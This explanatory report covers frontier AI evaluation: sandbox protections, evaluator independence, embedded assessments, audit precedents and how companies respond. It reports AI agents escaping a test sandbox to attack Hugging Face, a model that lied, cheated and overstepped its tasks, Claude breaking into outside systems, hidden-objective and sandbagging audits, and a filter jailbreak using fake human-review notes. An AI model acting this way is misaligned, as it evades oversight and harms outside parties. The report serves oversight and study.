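Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, offers a way to relax safeguards on the model while still protecting everyone else. Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, points out that an ordinary program doesn't change its strategy when it fails a test. An AI agent can try again, look elsewhere or ask another agent for help, so a difficult test can push it to search for a way out. Lu proposes five protections:

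- a second boundary around the sandbox, which the agents can't change, with simulated outside systems in between where testers can safely watch an escape attempt
- several supervisors, either people or AI systems, who judge risky actions from different points of view before the agent takes them
- an independent check that each control worked, for example by using network records to confirm that it blocked a connection
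- monitoring that never sends its findings back to the agent, so that the agent can't learn what the testers are watching for
- a shutdown procedure that also stops any work the agent has scheduled or given to others

The second boundary might have made the biggest difference in July. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got past it by using flaws nobody knew about. The outer controls can also be simpler than the agent they contain, since a rule that blocks all internet connections doesn't depend on knowing the agent's plan.

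Lu presents these as designs but doesn't report an experiment comparing them. Supervisors slow a test down, and a model may realise that a simulated company is fake, which would make the results harder to interpret. No shutdown procedure can recover data that an agent has already sent outside.

OpenAI has adopted some similar measures, including stronger isolation. It now requires monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. This addresses one cause of the attack, but it may also lower models' capability scores by making them give up on tasks they could have solved.

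### What testing has established

Most of these limits apply to tests that find nothing. A confirmed failure is much stronger evidence, because one working universal jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can fail, however the testers found it. The break-in at Hugging Face likewise proved that AI agents can work together to attack a real company.

Tests can also show that one system is better protected than another. FAR.AI used the same attacks on every model, and its ranking of them stayed the same when the researchers estimated the costs in other ways. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagship models also did well, so their good results weren't limited to a single release. Other developers can't reasonably say that defending against these attacks is impossible.

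A well-designed trial can give a rough upper limit on a risk. Hong and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 increased novices' success on a typical laboratory task by much more than 2.6-fold. The effect could still be large enough to be worrying, but the results rule out some of the more extreme predictions about those models.

Researchers are also getting better at checking whether their tests work. One way is to create a model with a known fault and see whether the test finds it, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective for auditors to find. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat for rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards what the grader supposedly wanted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A clean result means more when the test has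 caught faults like these, although a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find than one researchers put there.

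## Are outside checkers independent, and do they see enough?

Developers run most of the evaluations they publish, and outside evaluators have usually seen only a nearly finished model. This began to change in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let a few evaluators work inside their companies, but the companies still decide who comes in and what they see. Experience with audits of hiring software and factory pollution suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal, as does whether anyone enforces the rules.

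### Who runs the evaluations and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) gives the broadest picture so far. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves.

The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

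The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it can miss outside evaluations that a developer leaves out of its system card and funding that is not announced. The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon can count as much as a study that takes months. The map also does not test whether evaluators who take a developer's money reach more favorable conclusions about its models.

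In-house tests aren't necessarily worse than outside ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) ranks self-assessment as the least independent kind of assessment, but notes that a company's direct access to its own systems can make it more thorough. Outside assessors are usually more independent but have less access.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the lab gives it access. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as subordinates who rely on the companies for access. An evaluator that embarrassed a company might not be invited back, and its staff would know this even if no one made a threat.

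Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that there is a subtler kind of dependence, in which the competitive pressures that shape AI models also shape their tests. As developers learn what evaluators look for, their models get better at the tests without necessarily becoming safer. This could happen even if every evaluator were honest and had no financial ties to the industry.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter on what independence should require. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. No payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have full editorial control. The signers also want each company to host several evaluators and let them say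 publicly where they disagree.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a large number of evaluators. Governments could also assess the systems themselves, but they have struggled to do so. A person who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the effort needed teams inside the labs but lacked both the funding and the access.

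### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with public access can send requests to a model and read its answers. This can prove that a safeguard can fail, but the evaluator can't be sure which model is answering. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer could supply one version for the test and sell another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders check whether the two are the same without learning how either works.

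The next step is to show evaluators the probabilities behind the answers. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, then usually picks one partly at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), while one who sees the probabilities could find the 0.1% after asking once.

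A model's internals include its weights and its "activations", the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Evaluators with access to these can search for attacks more efficiently. They can also look for signs of evaluation awareness that don't appear in the model's written reasoning, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access for this reason.

Seeing a model's training data helps an evaluator interpret what the model does. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. The feat is less impressive if the training data included many such drawings of animals that people had posted online. Similarly, a model that solves a dangerous chemistry problem may be reasoning or repeating something in its training data, and which one it is doing affects what else it can probably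 do.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "mutual privacy" problem, since each side needs information that the other has good reason to hide. They found that most existing arrangements protect the developer but do little to protect the evaluator.

One recent pilot tried to protect both. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff wrote that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The pilot also involved AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. Hiding the prompts solves the problem for a fixed set of them, but it would be harder with evaluators who work in a developer's office, on the developer's computers, and make up new tests as they go.

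### The search for a hidden objective

Deeper access should help evaluators find problems, but researchers can measure how much it helps only if they already know what the problems are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created such a case by giving a model a secret goal and asking four teams to investigate it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. It also learned to exploit the others, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had acquired the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. When asked about its goals, it didn't disclose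 this one.

The teams didn't know what the researchers had done. Three of them could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and didn't find it.

This is the most direct evidence that access affects what an audit finds, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. A goal that a model acquired by accident probably wouldn't leave such clear evidence in the data.

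Later experiments of this kind had more mixed results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that Anthropic built to play the same game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly opposing AI regulation. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared its success rates. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only conversed with the model. Some tools worked well when the researchers tested them separately but helped the investigator little, possibly because it could not make good use of what they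 revealed.

The UK AI Security Institute tried a harder version, in which some of the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Taylor and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that the investigators could not reliably tell these models from honest ones, even when they could examine the internals. Further training worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to bring the sandbagging models to their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

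Together, these experiments make a good case for letting evaluators retrain a model and inspect its data as well as talk to it, but they don't support the assumption that an evaluator who can see inside a model will understand it.

### The first evaluators inside the labs

None of this access would have revealed Anthropic's missing filters or the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, because those faults lay outside the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the usual test of a final model shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm that begins during development. By then, a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor's training.

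*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

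An outsider working remotely could test a copy of such a system, but would have little way to tell whether it still matches the original, because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions. Embedded evaluators can examine the running system, ask the people who built it how it works, and follow up on something unexpected the same day. They can also check later whether a repair works.

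The second assessment was an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They read records of what the agents had written and done, which no outsider could have obtained by testing a model. When they found gaps, they asked how OpenAI had assembled the records and requested a fuller set.

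The investigators had six days, which was very little time for an incident of this size. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They learned far more than the public could have, but they depended on OpenAI for the evidence.

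Charnock and colleagues recommend making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to receive anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They say the assessments should at least cover how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models are aligned.

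The main objection is that evaluators would learn trade secrets, including some they overheard by accident. Other industries have found ways to manage this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under similar rules could pose less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor.

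Evaluators will sometimes find things a company doesn't want published. Charnock and colleagues think companies largely have to accept this, because an assessment that couldn't embarrass anyone would offer little assurance. But while assessments remain voluntary, companies that agree to them risk embarrassment that other companies avoid.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for that phase.

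| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
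| Goodfire | What a model's internals show during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Embedded assessment gives outsiders access to material that evaluators have rarely seen, such as training records, unreleased models and unedited reasoning. But Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

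NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

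The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public.

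Apollo has stronger rights in one respect, since OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. However, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a test, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

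Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. This right is a useful protection because readers can discount a report whose conclusions rest on missing evidence, but it doesn't give them that evidence.

Goodfire's role is the least independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but its purpose isn't to tell the public whether they are safe. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge.

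OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to exploit an unfixed weakness. It is harder to justify for a finding about poor management, which attackers could not use.

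### From access to evidence

Even complete access wouldn't make an assessment convincing by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and considers how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. During the six days at OpenAI, the investigators had more records than they could read, so more records alone would not have made them more certain.

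Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating an AI evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If it searches a million records and finds nothing, it will have shown only that its search method recognised no attempts in those records. To support the broader claim, it would also have to show that the records cover most internal use and that the method catches attempts when they occur. It could test the method by planting fake attempts among the records.

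An assessor also needs enough staff to do this, and a company that takes the findings into account. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without access, resources and some influence on the company's decisions. Apollo would benefit from more of all three, but the warning also applies to its own work, and other industries provide some evidence for it.

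### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws so far to require independent audits of AI systems. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer hires the auditor and must publish a summary of the results.

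The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8 (20 ÷ 25). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tools (3.3%).

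The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company might publish nothing because it uses no such tool, because it believes a manager makes the real decision, or because it is ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

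The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, partly because neither the public nor city staff knew where complaints should go. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

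The law's rules on independence had no effect where employers never commissioned an audit. Some of these problems would be easier to avoid in frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers, most are well known, and a regulator can define them by revenue or computing power. But some of a developer's systems could still go unaudited if the developer decides which ones an audit covers. A regulator without technical staff could also miss violations at a frontier developer, as New York's regulator did with employers whose websites were public.

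### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a randomised trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

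The researchers left 240 plants under the usual rules. For the other 233, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant had no choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit, regardless of the plant's actual emissions.

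Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and those that had been polluting the most made the largest cuts. Unlike the evidence on AI evaluators, these results include a direct measure of harm. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, they can attribute the difference to the new rules.

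The trial tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonuses. Gujarat also had several advantages that AI regulators lack. The law set numerical limits, a technician could check a reading by returning to the same chimney, and the regulator could close a plant. An AI evaluator has no agreed limit to compare a model with. Perhaps only two or three organisations can assess a particular risk, so there would be few to assign at random.

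The incentive to please the client should transfer better to AI audits. A plant in Gujarat could pressure its auditor without tying the fee to a good result, because it could hire someone else the next year. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own auditors and verifiers, which the evidence from Gujarat suggests is a serious weakness. A public body could assign them instead, and a common fund could pay them.

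Repeat measurements are possible in AI too. A developer could keep an exact copy of each model an evaluator tests, so a second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. Configuration records and logs would allow similar checks on how the developer runs its safeguards.

Changing how evaluators are paid wouldn't end their dependence on the labs for access. METR and Transluce work without payment from the labs, but the labs can decline to invite them back. In Gujarat, the auditors had a legal reason to be at the plant and could put their instruments in the chimney themselves. AI evaluators would need a comparable right to enter the company and collect evidence themselves, which OpenAI's pilots don't provide.

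## Do companies change course when problems are found?

Companies sometimes change course, and a few cases are well documented. OpenAI cancelled a model in September 2026 because it did badly in safety tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults that government testers reported. But for most of the serious problems that outsiders have published since 2023, no company has publicly described a specific fix, so the public can't tell how many remain.

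### 1,120 findings and what companies did about them

Stephen Casper and three colleagues made the largest count, which the Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026 as *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

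Most of the findings did not call for a response. The researchers counted a finding as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. Because the companies wrote the frameworks, they can't easily object that outsiders imposed the standard. But many of the frameworks are vague, so deciding what falls under them takes some judgement.

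For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company itself had publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

Suppose a university team reports that requests written in code get a named chatbot to explain how to attack a power station. The finding counts as having a response if the developer retrains its filter and writes in the next system card that the team's report prompted the change. It doesn't count if the developer retrains the filter without telling anyone, or announces that it takes such reports seriously but mitigates nothing.

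The Belfer Center study also looked for responses from policymakers. It documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Why a missing response doesn't prove inaction

The public record contains no suitable response to 86% of significant findings. The share of problems that companies left unfixed could be much smaller, because companies may not document and credit every fix. If they did so for every fix, they fixed only 14% of the problems. If they did so for one fix in four, they fixed about 56%, and if for one in seven, they fixed nearly all of them. We can't tell from the public record which of these is closest to the truth.

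Companies may fix a problem quietly for security or legal reasons, or they may have withdrawn the model by the time the report came out. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 came too late for the study, but it shows how a real repair could be left out of the study's count. The study's definition would include the repair only if OpenAI itself had documented it and credited the finding.

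Some findings never reach the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that an "exit clause" in an evaluator's agreement can let the developer block adverse findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place. A count based on published reports misses these findings, whether or not the company acted on them. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and let it publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

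The 14% could also be too generous, because the definition asks for a documented mitigation and doesn't ask whether the mitigation worked.

Casper, who led the study, has argued since 2025 that governments should make third-party assessments compulsory. The result helps Casper's case, and the study ends by recommending more formal oversight. But a company that thinks the figure is unfair can respond by publishing the fixes it made.

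The study is weak evidence that companies ignore outside evaluators, but much stronger evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies have acted on their findings. This is a problem even if companies made most of the repairs. An evaluator who hears nothing doesn't know whether there is anything to retest, and a hospital choosing between two chatbots may read about a fault in one of them and have no way to learn whether it has been fixed.

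The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one such procedure. The company would send the verifier, and the body that oversees verifiers, a record of what it had done about a finding and why. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the repair hadn't caused related faults. For example, a filter retrained to catch coded requests might start to miss plain ones.

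This would add fairly little work for a company that had already fixed the problem, and it would distinguish problems that were fixed without an announcement from reports that were ignored. A company could also say openly that it considers a finding too minor to act on, which is sometimes reasonable.

### Repairs after government testing

The clearest repairs followed tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, and Anthropic described several in a 2025 account of their work. The testers got past an early version of Anthropic's filters by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the filters didn't detect them. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of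 attack.

OpenAI published a similar account in September 2025. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could in some circumstances have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

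In these cases, government staff found the fault and the company decided what to do about it. Neither institute could require a repair. The companies had strong reasons of their own to act, since a flaw that lets a stranger impersonate a customer is bad for business regardless of catastrophic risk. It is also easy to agree to a patch that takes a day, so these cases are little evidence of what a company would do if a repair delayed a launch by three months.

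Most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies, which chose what to describe and would have had much less reason to write about faults they left unfixed. Their accounts show that government testing can lead to real repairs, but not how often it does.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

Giving up a launch costs a company much more than a patch does, so OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of what it will do when safety is expensive. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

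OpenAI's own staff found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted things outside its assigned tasks. These faults are serious in any model, and worse in one sold mainly on needing less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told reporters that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

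The company also made the decision itself, and no regulator is publicly known to have asked for it. This is encouraging because it shows that internal tests can stop a launch at a company under great commercial pressure. However, the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves unclear where the bar was, how far below it the model fell, and whether earlier models would have cleared it.

The timing makes the case harder to interpret. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Another rogue model would have been especially damaging to the company at that moment, and the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

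OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. The company may have fixed the faults in that time, or the newer model may have done better for unrelated reasons. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same alignment tests to find out.

Even if the cancellation had happened earlier, it would not have changed the Belfer Center figures, because the study covers only what third parties found. A company's own testers may well have more influence than outsiders, since they work with the people who decide on a launch and can raise a problem before the company has announced anything.

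### How well companies keep their promises

A company can also decide how it will respond to test results before it sees them. Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks are meant to do this, because a commitment is most useful when the results make it inconvenient to keep.

AI companies made their first large set of promises to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Researchers later scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

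As in the Belfer count, a zero here means that the company hadn't published anything that earned a mark. The company may still have protected its weights and withheld the details because they could help a thief. But it could confirm that an outside firm had tested its security without revealing much, so secrecy only partly explains the low scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

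The grades combine many judgements, and a different panel might have given higher ones. More usefully, the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Outsiders can check this by comparing two versions of a published policy, and SaferAI's review of safety frameworks had already found examples in 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition of the ranking, so a company can move up while weakening its commitments.

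The most discussed case is Anthropic's revision of its framework in February 2026. The original, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepted that the pressure on the company was real but didn't think it had led to unreasonable decisions.

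A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while the others go on, the world still gets the dangerous technology, but from companies that were less willing to stop. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid this, and Amodei has since asked for one. But competitors were also racing ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. If competition is a good enough reason to drop it, the promise would have held only when it was easy to keep.

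Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic. They reasoned that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies supplying the money won't tolerate promises that get in the way of a return. Even a company founded to pursue safety would have to satisfy these funders to keep building models.

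The retreats of 2026 fit this prediction, but other decisions that year don't. OpenAI gave up a launch, and Anthropic, which had already dropped its promise to pause, delayed training its next model by about two months to improve its security and alignment. A company may act cautiously without a commitment, and it may abandon one when it expects the commitment to apply. Whether a company has made a promise is therefore weak evidence of what it will do next.

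### What the European Commission can order

Many people want governments to be able to make companies respond to problems, partly because voluntary promises are weak. The European Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

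The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about their duty to evaluate and reduce risks.

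The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to help it test models. These steps may matter as much as the fines. An evaluator or employee whose warning a company has ignored can now take it to an authority with the power to act on it.

The first serious test is how companies responded to two sets of break-ins. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, Claude got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Anthropic said that a setup error had given Claude live internet access, although its instructions described a closed simulation, and that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) also summarises the companies' promises. OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its testing systems, and Anthropic said it would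 monitor test activity more closely and oversee its outside testing partners better.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which is based partly on reporting by Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked the leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replied. The legal power to demand answers has therefore obtained something that voluntary cooperation did not, but the public can't judge how much because the replies are confidential.

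The Commission had taken no further action by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

A case may fail for reasons unrelated to how the companies behaved. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Hugging Face attack also took place in July, before the enforcement powers began, although the underlying duties were already in force.

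If the lawyers are right, the EU could punish a company for putting a dangerous model on the market but not for running a dangerous experiment in the laboratory. That gap would be large, because the best-known harm to outsiders in 2026 came from experiments.

The Commission also faces criticism within the EU for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported in October (Uuk, 2026). By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, is not a neutral observer, but the concern is reasonable because enforcement requires people to read the companies' answers, decide whether they are true and, if necessary, test the models.

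### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and asked a San Francisco Superior Court judge to order changes in how the company works, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

California says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals.

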